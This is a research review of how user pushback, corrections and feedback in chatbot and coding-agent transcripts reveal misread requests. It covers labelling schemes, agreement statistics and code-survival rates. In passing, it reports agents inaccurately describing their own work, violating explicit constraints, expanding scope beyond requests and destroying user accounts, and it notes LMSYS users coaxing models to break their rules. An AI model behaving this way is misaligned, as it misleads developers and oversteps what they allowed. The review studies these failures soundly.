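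Users can correct a system just by repeating themselves. *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* reports that callers to DIALOGOS, an Italian railway information system, very often corrected it by repeating themselves more loudly, without saying "no". Typed messages have no volume, so the same correction in a chat would look like any other repeat. A detector that accepted only explicit third-position repairs would therefore probably identify misread requests with good precision, but it would miss an unknown share of them.

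### Five types of feedback

Research on chat logs mostly uses broader categories. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) defines five types of feedback that users give without being asked. One author then looked for them in conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models.

| Type of feedback | Example | Cases found |
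|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The 101 cases came from 77 of the 223 conversations that remained after the author removed unsuitable ones. A second annotator went through some of the same conversations. The two annotators' agreement on what counted as feedback was 0.65 by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

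The table doesn't show how often the models misread a request. Judging by the examples, a third-position repair could fall into either of the top two rows, depending on whether the user began with "actually" or "no". Both rows also contain other messages, such as word-for-word repeats and corrections of facts.

The counts also don't show how many errors went unmentioned. For comparison, the team cites a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which annotators found 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. Even if each piece of feedback concerned a different error, users would have responded to only 23% of the errors. People may expect more from current systems and complain more readily, but the sample suggests that silence is not reliable evidence of approval.

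The team also had a language model, Mixtral, search for feedback in the same conversations. It flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Some of the mistakes are debatable. One user said they were interested in how the model worked, received a general answer and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for something missing from the answer, while the human annotator labeled it a new question.

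### How much of a chat is feedback?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, kept the five types but labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these conversations, 75 came from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, a collection of chats by people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact type.

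By their count, most later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward contained feedback. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 and 24 of 25 did. The LMSYS figures overstate how common feedback is, because the team reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found some. But the WildChat conversations were a random sample, so selection does not explain their higher share.

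Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, got a very different result with WildChat data. They had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, label 10,000 follow-up messages, and it rated about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. They checked 200 of the labels by hand and found that most of the negative and positive ones were right. Among the neutral messages, about 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer and 14% were relevant follow-up questions.

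Counting those follow-up questions as feedback would raise the total from 18% to only about 29%, whereas Liu and colleagues found feedback in 92% of the WildChat messages they counted. Their sample was small, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap this wide. The two teams must have distinguished comments on the last answer from new requests very differently. A kappa of 0.70 shows that two colleagues can apply the same guidelines consistently, but not that another team would make the same distinction.

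The teams also differ on what a follow-up question means. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a request for clarification as mildly negative, because the answer lacked something the user expected. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as a positive sign, because they suggest the user is engaged. So the question about running the model on one's own computer could count as negative feedback in one dataset and positive feedback in the other.

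Automatic detection adds further errors. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with their own prompt. It distinguished feedback from no feedback with 81% accuracy on three-message excerpts that always ended in feedback. On whole conversations, its accuracy fell to 42%, with 61% precision and 36% recall. The prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave 76% precision and 27% recall.

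These precisions are lower than a program would have achieved by flagging every message. By the team's counts, 271 of 327 later messages contained feedback, so such a program would have been right 83% of the time. The scores for the new prompt are more consistent with about 67% of messages containing feedback, perhaps because they cover a slightly different set of messages, but flagging everything would still have been more precise than the model. A larger or newer model would probably do better, as the hand check of gpt-oss-120b suggests, but it would still only be reproducing one team's reading of the text.

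### Complaints and praise that mislead

Even if a detector finds every complaint, the answers may not be to blame. A vague request tends to get a poor answer, and the complaint that follows reflects the request at least as much as the answer. To look for this effect, Liu and colleagues scored the quality of 1,000 prompts that had led to negative feedback, 1,000 that had led to praise and 1,000 random ones from each collection. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to complaints were slightly worse than random ones, but WildChat showed no such difference. The team's automatic detector had sorted the prompts and probably put some in the wrong group, which could hide part of a real difference.

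Praise was even less reliable, because it can be evidence of a good answer on one site and a bad one on another. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise had the highest quality, as expected if users were thanking the model for answering a clear request well. In LMSYS, they had the lowest. LMSYS comes from a website where visitors compare models and often test their limits, and many of these prompts came from people trying to get a model to break its rules, who praised it to encourage it to go further. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than the others, and the team noticed that users tended to praise answers to requests the model should have refused.

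When a model correctly declines a harmful request, the user may object. The log then contains a rejection even though the model understood the request and responded as it should have. Peng and colleagues call such feedback unjustified. These cases are rare, and the team corrected about 572 of them while building a dataset of 186,000 examples. Leaving them uncorrected, however, would have made a model trained on the data much worse at recognising when a refusal was right. Liu and colleagues also found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group they examined, so refusals can't explain most complaints.

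The experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that users dislike refusals in general. Participants rated themselves most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with invented ones and least satisfied with refusals. Users would therefore be more satisfied with a system that invented an answer than with one that admitted it had none, at least until they learned the answer was invented.

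Users can also be dissatisfied because they expect too much. *WildFeedback* (2024), which sorts expressions of dissatisfaction in chat logs by cause, attributes 4.82% to unrealistic expectations, 3.86% to requests that the system had ignored, and 6.99% to style. These causes are inferred from the transcripts, so they are subject to the same doubts as the labels above.

### Follow-up queries and the quality of the answer

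The labels so far describe what a message looks like. In *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared follow-up messages with separate ratings of the preceding answers. They studied Naver Cue:, a Korean conversational search engine. They derived 18 patterns from laboratory sessions with 72 participants, seven for why people continued and 11 for how. GPT-4, which was about 73% accurate on a test set of laboratory sessions, then sorted 2,061 follow-ups from the live service into these patterns. Trained evaluators, not the users, rated the answers.

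Answers got lower ratings when the user then restated what they were looking for, removed or replaced a condition, or criticised the response. Requests for more detail were not linked to lower ratings. This broadly agrees with the research on search logs, where people who replaced words had failed more often than people who added them.

The evaluators also scored separate aspects of each answer, including whether it had understood the intent of the query. Answers stood out for containing too little information when users next restated their intent, and for seeming untrustworthy when users next reacted to the answer itself. This suggests that many restatements followed uninformative answers rather than misread queries. But the team had removed cases in which an answer failed completely or the evaluators could not tell what the user wanted, and these probably included many of the clearest misreadings.

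### What the users themselves reported

When users label their own conversations, outsiders don't have to guess what they wanted. For *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 511 cases of dissatisfaction from 107 people, who identified the unsatisfactory responses in their own conversations and chose the reasons from a list. The most common reason was that ChatGPT had failed to grasp their intent, although they considered inaccurate information more serious. The intent category also covers ignored instructions and a disappointing tone, so it is broader than misunderstanding alone.

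*WildFeedback*, by contrast, reports that dissatisfaction often came from factual problems. The difference may arise because the two studies used different conversations and categories, but it may also be that outsiders can check a fact more easily than they can tell what someone wanted. Participants in the ChatGPT study often did nothing about an answer that had dissatisfied them, so their next message may show no sign of it.

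In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used the English part of these data to test how much a user's next message reveals about the previous response. A message counted as dissatisfied if it directly followed a response the user had reported as unsatisfactory, as 147 of 824 messages (17.8%) did.

The team scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve. Each method ranks the messages from most to least suspicious, and its score is the average precision over all levels of recall as the threshold is lowered. A random ranking scores about 17.8%, the base rate, and a perfect one 100%. The table shows scores for three of the methods: BERT-small, a small language model trained on part of the data; GPT-5.1, which received only instructions; and an outlier detector, which looks for messages unlike the rest.

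| Text given to the method | BERT-small | GPT-5.1 | Outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous answer only | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| Next user message only | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Previous answer and next message | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| Next message and the user's previous one | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

All of these scores are above chance, but none is high. BERT-small did about as well with the answer alone as with the user's reaction to it, so the reaction added almost nothing. GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, did worse when it could see both the answer and the reaction. In one false alarm, a user who had been asking about a search function pasted in the name of another function. This was a normal next step, but the change of subject apparently looked like dissatisfaction.

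There is too little data for fine comparisons between methods. Messages from the same conversation could also appear in both the training and the test set, which may have made the trained models look slightly better than they are. Still, even the best of these methods had trouble finding the messages that followed an answer the user disliked, whereas annotators who read the same transcript can largely agree on which messages look like feedback.

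Repeated requests sometimes indicated dissatisfaction. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, reported those ten as unsatisfactory, and then asked for "5 more". The request for "5 more" is as ambiguous as the one for another 20 summer-camp themes, and Saito and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain very similar messages with opposite labels.

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, instead had participants rate about 2,100 of their own conversations with an assistant, each as a whole, on a five-point scale. Given two conversations with different ratings, a language model that read the full transcripts picked the better-rated one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that saw only the timing of messages and the similarity between them was right 68% of the time, which was not significantly different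 statistically. Combining the two raised accuracy to 80%, so timing and similarity contained some information that the language model had not extracted from the text.

Each extra turn was associated with a rating about 0.08 points lower. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in satisfaction across 378 coding chats, though they assessed satisfaction from the logs. Longer conversations in those chats also focused increasingly on fixing errors. In Gooding and Grefenstette's data, ratings were also higher when a user's messages were more consistent with one another. In web search, by contrast, people whose successive queries were similar tended to fail. Similar messages in a chat may just mean that the user is working steadily on one thing.

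An assistant can also misunderstand users without their reporting dissatisfaction. Saito and colleagues collected a small set of Japanese conversations in which users labelled their own dissatisfaction. When one user asked about a programme on terrestrial television, the assistant replied that it had found no plans for a repeat and listed streaming services. The user answered, "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television." This is very close to a textbook third-position repair, but the user had not marked the assistant's reply as unsatisfactory. A detector trained on such labels would learn to treat the user's message as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though the assistant had probably misunderstood the request.

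## Coding-agent transcripts: how often users push back and how often the goal was misread

In the September 2026 release of SWE-chat, developers pushed back after about 46% of their prompts and interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns. Baumann and colleagues calculated both rates from the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the release's almost 18,000 sessions. By their count, developers did one or the other after half of their prompts. A language model also scored every session for success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored 50 or more.

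### Frequent pushback in successful sessions

These figures are compatible because the pushback rate describes prompts and the success score describes sessions. Sessions averaged about 13 prompts, and longer ones count for more in the pushback rate than in the success score. Suppose nine developers each send two prompts in one session and never push back, while a tenth sends 30 prompts, 24 of which push back. Half of the 48 prompts are then pushback, although nine of the ten sessions contain none.

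A score of 50 is also a low threshold. The scoring instructions give 50 to 69 to sessions that made meaningful progress but left a significant part unfinished or a known defect in place. They also allow for repeated user corrections over a single issue, so a session can pass despite a good deal of pushback.

Pushback can also help a session end well. In the invented session, the shop developer complained about the reminder and the invoices page, and the agent then fixed both. Anyone who scored that session by its final state would call it a success.

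### A success score that depends on the signal

Sessions with more pushback very likely have lower success scores, but that wouldn't validate pushback as evidence, because the scoring instructions would produce the same result even if pushback revealed nothing about the work. Under those instructions, the judge must treat a user's repeated instruction or correction as a sign that the agent was inefficient, then count re-explaining and correcting again as signs of a poor user experience. The judge must also weigh the ending heavily and treat an abrupt stop as negative. Two sessions could finish with identical, working code and still get different scores because one developer had to ask twice.

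*Beyond Clicks* had the same problem when its annotators judged a query after seeing the next one. The dependence is stronger here because it is explicit in the instructions.

Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest scores, between 2 and 15. In one of the two most common patterns, the user interrupted and the session ended before the agent had delivered anything useful. The interruption is both the signal and the reason for the low score, and the developer may have stopped the agent for many reasons, including a mistake in their own prompt. In the other pattern, the agent produced work unrelated to the request, which is much better evidence of a misread goal. One session scored 10 because the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite corrections, without checking its assumptions.

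The scores are also imprecise. Two human annotators put sessions in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.76), but their agreement on the scores themselves was only 0.50, where 1 would be perfect. Because some users discard the agent's work without saving the session, the collection probably underrepresents failures. Testing the signal independently would require running the final code or asking the developer.

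### How many of the flagged messages are pushback

Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, classified each prompt as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or no pushback, based on the conversation up to that prompt. On 100 messages that two of the researchers had labelled, its accuracy in separating pushback from other messages was 79%. A larger model reached 83%, but the team considered it too expensive to run on whole transcripts.

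With that accuracy, one can estimate how many of the flagged messages are real. Suppose the model is right equally often about pushback and about other messages. If t is the true share of pushback, then

0.457 = 0.79 × t + 0.21 × (1 − t)

t = (0.457 − 0.21) / (0.79 − 0.21) ≈ 0.43

Of 1,000 prompts, about 426 are then real pushback. The model correctly flags 336 of these and wrongly flags 121 of the other 574. Its total of 457 flags is close to the true number of pushbacks because the 90 misses and 121 false alarms nearly cancel out. The overall rate is therefore fairly accurate, even though only 74% of the individual flags are correct.

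The errors may not be evenly split between false alarms and misses. If all of them were false alarms, the true rate would be about 25% and the precision 54%, whereas if all were misses, the true rate would be about 67% and every flag would be correct. Under the labelling instructions, the model should lean towards pushback in doubtful cases if a message contains words such as "undo", "broken" or "I said", and away from it if the message reads like an ordinary next step.

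The agreement between the two human annotators helps narrow this range. They gave the same answer for 94.4% of 90 messages, with a kappa of 0.888, which is possible only if they labeled either about 45% or about 55% of the messages as pushback. If the messages were a random sample, the symmetric estimate is roughly right, and precision is about 76% if the pushback rate is 45% and 87% if it is 55%. With a sample of 90, either pushback rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

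The model was less reliable at identifying the type of pushback. It put 67 of the 100 messages in the right one of four categories, so in about 12 cases, roughly three in ten of the pushbacks it detected, it mislabelled the type. A count of corrections alone is therefore much less reliable than a count of all pushback.

### What the pushback was about

These categories would not isolate misread goals even with perfect labelling. "Correction" covers both "I said X not Y", which suggests the agent misread the request, and "on second thought, skip the tests", where the user has changed their mind. Failure reports include "same error, try again", which a developer might send because the agent's fix was wrong or because a server was down.

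Most of the pushback probably didn't come from users changing their minds. By the team's labels for behaviour over whole sessions, users changed the goal in only 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. Users much more often kept to one goal while correcting the agent, though they may still have revised many small requirements along the way.

The rate of pushback also depends on the kind of work. It reached 74% for prompts about the visible parts of websites and apps, well above the average. Agents may be worse at this work, but appearance is also partly a matter of taste. A developer can also see at once that a button is in the wrong place, but may not notice a mistake in a database query for weeks.

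Claude Code has a mode in which it prepares a plan before changing any files. The step that ends this mode makes up 0.1% of all the agents' actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Baumann and colleagues infer that users often redirect the agent once they have seen its plan. Some of those plans must have rested on a misreading. Others may have followed the request faithfully and shown the developer what it would involve. In either case, the developer stopped the agent before it had done any damage, which leaves far less to fix than when a developer complains afterwards.

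Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so developers discover most of the ambiguity in their requests when they see the result.

### Extracting episodes of misalignment

Understanding what developers objected to requires reading each complaint together with the request it refers to. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to do this for 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of the sessions, 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had saved to public repositories.

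The model read each whole session, with the developer's messages in full and long agent turns shortened in the middle. It looked for episodes in which the agent failed to do what the developer said, or to infer what they meant, and the developer visibly objected. For each episode, it wrote a short account of the developer's aim, the agent's departure from it, the correction and the consequences, with quotations and their turn numbers.

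The second pass, which kept 53.9% of the candidates, judged each account by its quotations alone and rejected the rest for the following reasons.

| Reason for rejecting a candidate | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The agent may have done the work outside the visible log | 35.7% |
| A claim of misread intent without any correction by the developer | 19.6% |
| Criticism of an unrequested action to which nobody objected | 15.0% |
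| The session ended before the agent could finish | 13.0% |
| The claim depends on facts about the project that are not in the log | 8.7% |
| Other reasons | 8.1% |

The result depends on the wording of the second pass. When the team removed the list of reasons and kept only the general criterion, the second pass retained 74% of candidates in a test, up from 56%. They read 30 of the newly accepted episodes and found 27 false positives.

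Two annotators then reviewed 200 of the surviving episodes, which gave the precision of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.96). They also rated completeness on 30 whole sessions from 0 to 2. The average was 1.77, so the method appears to find most of what it is designed to find. The team repeated the process on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 362 valid episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4. The mix of symptoms was similar.

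The 0.93 precision is for detecting that the developer objected to something the agent did wrong. To tell whether the agent misread the goal, one has to look at how the team classified the episodes.

### Symptoms and causes

The team labeled each of the 16,118 episodes with at least one symptom, which describes what went wrong. About 30% had more than one, so the symptoms' shares add up to more than 100%.

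| Symptom | All sessions | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
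| Ran a wrong or malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Misread intent is a common complaint but not the most common one. It plays a part in just over a quarter of developers' objections to what an agent has done.

The separate labels for cause are less certain, since the two annotators agreed on only 65% of them and the model matched their final answer on 72%.

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
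| Failed to follow a clear instruction, for no visible reason | 36.5% |
| Impossible to determine from the log | 26.9% |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.4% |
| Acted before gathering enough information | 11.1% |
| Expanded the scope of the task | 9.5% |
| Lost track of earlier context | 4.3% |
| Followed its defaults over an explicit instruction | 2.4% |

An underspecified request was a cause in 44% of the episodes of misread intent. For example, a developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, evidently having expected buttons. This could be called a misreading, although another developer might have been pleased with the same response to the same request. If such cases belong with the unstated first column in the invoice example, the remaining misreadings make up about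 15% of all episodes (0.27 × 0.56).

That 15% may leave out some misread goals. The annotation instructions define misread intent as a case in which the request "left interpretive room" and the agent filled it wrongly. If the developer stated the instruction literally, the episode counts as a violated constraint. For example, a developer might write "change the button in the popup" and the agent might misread this and change the button in the list. This is an intent failure in the strictest sense, because the goal was clear and the agent misunderstood it, but under these definitions annotators may well label it a violated constraint.

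The recorded causes also don't separate agents that misunderstood an instruction from agents that understood it and did something else. The team attributed about 74% of constraint violations to a failure to follow an instruction, a residual category it uses when nothing in the log explains the failure. That category presumably includes both kinds of agent. Many of the examples look like the second kind, such as agents that kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them not to. But the share of true intent failures could be well above 15%, and the published categories don't show what it is.

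The boundary is also blurred in practice. In one episode classed as a constraint violation, an agent setting up passwordless login made changes that destroyed existing user accounts, which infuriated the developer. According to the description, though, the agent should have inferred the constraint, so by the team's own definitions it was not a literal instruction. In another episode, a developer asked why one slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format, and the developer replied that the whole presentation should be landscape. The team labelled this as both misread intent and doing more than asked, two symptoms that often occur together.

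### What a definition based on pushback leaves out

Tang and colleagues count an episode only when the developer visibly objects, so they miss cases where the developer quietly fixes the code, discards it or never notices the error.

The second pass rejected about 2,700 claims that the agent had misread the developer's intent in cases where the developer never corrected it. Rejecting them was right, because the model was guessing at what the developer wanted. But some of the guesses may have been correct, so the roughly 4,300 episodes of misread intent that remained could be a substantial undercount.

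The gaps are also uneven. The team expects developers to object to violated constraints and unrequested changes more reliably than to small coding errors, which they can fix themselves. Misread intent probably falls in between. A developer who gave an explicit instruction can point to it, but one whose unstated wish the agent got wrong may just ask for a change, which looks like the progressive specification that is normal in these sessions. Constraint violations may therefore rank first in the table partly because they are easier to complain about.

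The definition also affects the findings about recovery. Only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. The data exclude cases where an agent notices a misreading and fixes it before the developer reacts, so the 3.0% figure may understate how often agents catch their own mistakes.

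The number of episodes per developer message fell significantly between February 2025 and April 2026. Constraint violations and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, while the share of misread intent showed no significant trend within either editor or command-line sessions. If ordinary follow-up requests did not become rarer at the same pace, a message that looks like pushback is now weaker evidence of a misreading than it was in early 2025.

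### From episodes to a rate per message

The same study found 0.132 episodes per developer message in code editors and 0.051 at the command line. Multiplying each rate by the share of episodes with misread intent gives about 3.7 visible misreadings per 100 messages in editors and 1.2 at the command line.

The command-line figure is far below the 46% pushback rate, even though about 70% of the command-line sessions came from SWE-chat. This is partly because one episode can contain several angry messages. The extraction also excluded anything that had not materially held the developer up, whereas the SWE-chat labels include small adjustments, changed requirements and a fair number of false alarms.

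If each misreading at the command line drew three messages of pushback, these would make up 3.7 of every 100 messages. The SWE-chat labeller flags about 46 of every 100, so a flagged message would have about an 8% chance of concerning a misread goal. If the extraction had missed half of the misreadings, the chance would be 16%, and misreadings counted as constraint violations would raise it further. The calculation is rough because the two studies used different labellers and their sessions only partly overlap. Still, it is hard to find assumptions under which most of the pushback in SWE-chat concerns a misread goal.

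### Was the complaint fair?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen language models, uses 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at the team's company. A language model labelled each user message after the first as a positive, negative or neutral reaction to the assistant's last response, then separately recorded whether the reaction was fair.

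In one of the calibration examples, an assistant suggests reading a file that another program has locked, and the user writes, "This is ridiculous—you can't even read a file?" The model should label this as negative but unfair, because the assistant had no control over the lock. As in the invoice example, the failure came from outside the assistant, and none of the SWE-chat categories covers that.

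The scheme also labels a message neutral when the user says they have changed their mind, without any sign of dissatisfaction, or supplies a preference they had not mentioned. For example, if the assistant builds a login with one technique and the user, who had not specified one, writes "Use session-based authentication instead", the label is neutral. The SWE-chat instructions would probably make this a correction, because they class "actually, let's do X instead" as one.

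With these rules, 20.0% of the messages were labelled negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral. Differences in users and tools explain some of the gap between this 20% and SWE-chat's 46%, but the rules must also explain much of it. The Qwen team told its labeller to choose neutral when in doubt, reasoning that missing a signal is better than mislabelling one.

Of the negative messages, 56.6% were about errors in execution and 21.1% about misunderstandings. Another 8.9% were about omissions, 6.3% about actions beyond the request, and the rest about slow or unclear work. Since 20.0% of all messages were negative, about 4.2 in every 100 messages complained of a misunderstanding, if the labels are right. That is close to the 3.7 for code editors in the study by Tang and colleagues.

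The labelling instructions allow only one reason per message and rank execution errors above misunderstandings, so a message that reports both counts only as an execution error. This lowers the share of misunderstandings, but the published examples suggest that the label also covers more than misread goals, which raises it. "Not the button on the list, but the button text in the popup" is a clear case of a misread goal, and very close to Schegloff's third-position repair. But the same table includes a user who points out that an interface was deprecated, which corrects a fact, and one who rejects a database design in favour of another, which may be a disagreement about engineering.

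The labeller judged only about 0.8% of the negative messages to be unfair, a figure best read as the share of complaints whose unfairness was clear from the transcript alone. The labeller could not run the code, and the team had removed most of the assistant's tool output from the transcripts, so it had little basis for disagreeing with a user who said the program still failed. Senior engineers may well complain for good reasons, but the 0.8% is weak evidence that nearly all their complaints were justified or that fairness hardly matters as a source of error.

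As evidence that the labels are sound, the paper reports that, on average, 60.8% of messages in failed conversations were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. But the same model classified which conversations had failed, with the same complaints as input, so this check is circular, as SWE-chat's success score would be.

### Corrections, nudges and objectionable actions

Two other projects label pushback in order to compare agents. In *SWE-Together*, a model tags each message from the simulated user, and a message can carry several tags at once. A correction asserts that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. A nudge only implies doubt, for instance through a sceptical question. New requests, neutral checks, approvals and background information have tags of their own and don't count against the agent. The score is

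user correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

so a session with one correction and two nudges scores 1.4. Allowing several tags is a real improvement for a message such as "The filter works on the wrong date, and please add one for customers too", which a scheme with a single label would have to call either a complaint or a request. The weight of 0.2 reflects the idea that a nudge is softer, and the designers might as reasonably have chosen 0.1 or 0.5.

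Across seven models, this score had a correlation of −0.92 with the share of tasks the model solved. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest, needed 1.38 points of correction per task, and MiniMax-2.7, the weakest, needed 2.17. So when the user stays the same, better work goes with fewer corrections. But seven models is a small sample, and the simulated user is told to speak only when the agent's progress calls for it. It doesn't get bored, fix the code by hand or change its mind unprompted, so the correlation would almost certainly be weaker among real users. The score also combines misread goals with unfinished or faulty work, because all of them prompt corrections.

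*SWE-WhatIf* labels the agent's actions instead of the user's messages. A language model reads a recorded session and lists the actions that the user corrected, objected to or reverted. Kim and colleagues then replayed 89 sessions with a simulated user and two versions of the same agent, one told to avoid those actions and one told to repeat them. The version told to avoid them did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23.

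This is a sensible test of whether the listed actions mattered to the user as modelled, but the scoring gives the careful agent an advantage. The share of goals that an agent met is multiplied by

(messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1)

where neither count includes the opening request. Suppose both agents meet 80% of the goals, the real user sent five messages, and the simulated user sends three to the careful agent and seven to the other. The scores are then 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2 and 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.6. The careful agent wins although the finished work is equally good. The result therefore shows that avoiding these actions saves the user trouble, improves the work, or both. It can't show that the agent had misread anything, because a user may object just as strongly to a clumsy action taken in pursuit of the right goal.

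The schemes differ most in what they do with a user who has simply changed their mind.

| Scheme | Unit | A changed requirement | Label for a misread goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Message | Counts as a correction | None |
| Tang and colleagues | Episode | No episode unless the agent also erred | Yes, for requests open to interpretation |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Message | Neutral unless the user is dissatisfied | Yes, but it also covers some disagreements |
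| *SWE-Together* | Message | Counts as a request | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Agent action | The user drops one intent and raises another | None |

A company that wants to know how often its agent misreads goals could allow several labels per message, record changed requirements separately and judge fairness with access to the files. It would still have to decide how to label messages such as "could we paginate?"

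### Who is pushing back

The users behind these counts differ in how they supervise an agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), McCain, Millar and colleagues at Anthropic found that more experienced Claude Code users were more likely to let it act without approving each step, and also interrupted it more often. The two habits fit together because users who let the agent run can't object by withholding approval and have to stop it instead.

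In an invented example, an agent misreads the goal in 4 of every 100 turns, whoever is using it. A newcomer interrupts two of those turns and two others, for a rate of 4%. An experienced user interrupts three of the misread turns and seven others, for reasons such as a slow approach or an afterthought, for a rate of 10%. The experienced user's rate is two and a half times as high, although the agent misread both users equally often. Precision, the share of interruptions that follow a misreading, is 50% for the newcomer and 30% for the experienced user. Recall, the share of misreadings that are interrupted, is 50% for the newcomer and 75% for the experienced user. As a company's users gain experience, interruptions may therefore increase even if the agent improves.

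SWE-chat offers some evidence that supervision styles are stable. Baumann and colleagues gave each of the 589 users the behaviour label that fitted most of that person's sessions. On average, this label matched the label of an individual session 74.5% of the time. That figure overstates the consistency, because 22% of the users contributed only one session, which always matches the user's label.

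Tang and colleagues found that after a session with at least one episode of misalignment, the next session in the same repository had a 52% chance of containing another, compared with 34% after a session without one. They suggest that problems recur until someone deals with the source. Stable habits could also explain part of the difference, since some repositories will have a developer who objects often and others will have one who rarely does.

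How people write requests can change which agent looks best. Kim and colleagues ranked five models on 58 replayed sessions using their combined score for goals met and messages needed. GPT-6 Sol ranked first when the user's opening request was detailed and third when it was brief, while Claude Opus 5.5 did the reverse. With detailed requests, all five models achieved about equally many goals, but users had to write to the GPT models less often. Each session was replayed only once per model, so the exact ranks may not be reliable, but a team that compares agents by counting follow-up messages is partly measuring how its own developers write their first prompt.

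## Edits to the agent's work and sessions that end in silence

A developer who dislikes what an agent wrote can also fix or delete it by hand. The conversation may not show this, but the project's version history often does. Most software projects use Git, which stores a snapshot of the files each time a developer makes a commit, so a researcher can compare what the agent wrote with what the developer kept.

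### Tracing lines from the agent to the commit

The SWE-chat sessions come with the commits they led to, so Baumann and colleagues could follow the agents' code line by line. They started with the files as they were before the session and replayed each of the agent's changes in order. After each change, they compared the file with its previous version and tagged each line as old or written by the agent. They then checked which of the agent's lines appeared in the commit. They limited this analysis to the 47.7% of sessions whose lines they could match to a commit unambiguously.

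They calculate two rates:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines present when the agent finished

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, the developer complains, and the agent replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones. The agent has now written 120 lines, of which 100 remain. If the developer deletes 25 of those, rewrites 5 and commits the other 70, the coding efficiency is 58% (70 of 120) and the survival rate is 70% (70 of 100).

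In SWE-chat, the coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate 65.4%. Developers deleted 29.8% of the lines that agents wrote, and agents overwrote another 8.1%, typically because the user had pushed back and told them to redo something. That leaves only about 2.7% for lines that developers rewrote, so developers who don't want the agent's code mostly leave it out rather than repair it.

A line survives only if the developer keeps it unchanged and in place, so moving a function to another file counts as deleting it. To find out how often this happens, the team examined 100 deletions by hand. In 92 cases, the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. In four, it reappeared with few changes, and in another four, the committed code somewhat resembled the agent's. If all eight counted as survivors and the sample is typical, the 59.4% would rise by only about 2.4 percentage points.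 Most of the deletions are therefore real, though a developer may also delete a test script because it is no longer needed.

In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which the team calls vibe coding, 65.0% of the agent's lines survived. In sessions where the developer and the agent both contributed, 55.9% did. The team points out that the higher figure may reflect better work or less scrutiny. An automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in the vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in the shared ones. That fits with less scrutiny, although the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. But users pushed back about equally often in both groups, so the vibe coders were not accepting everything. Perhaps many of them tried the program without reading its code.

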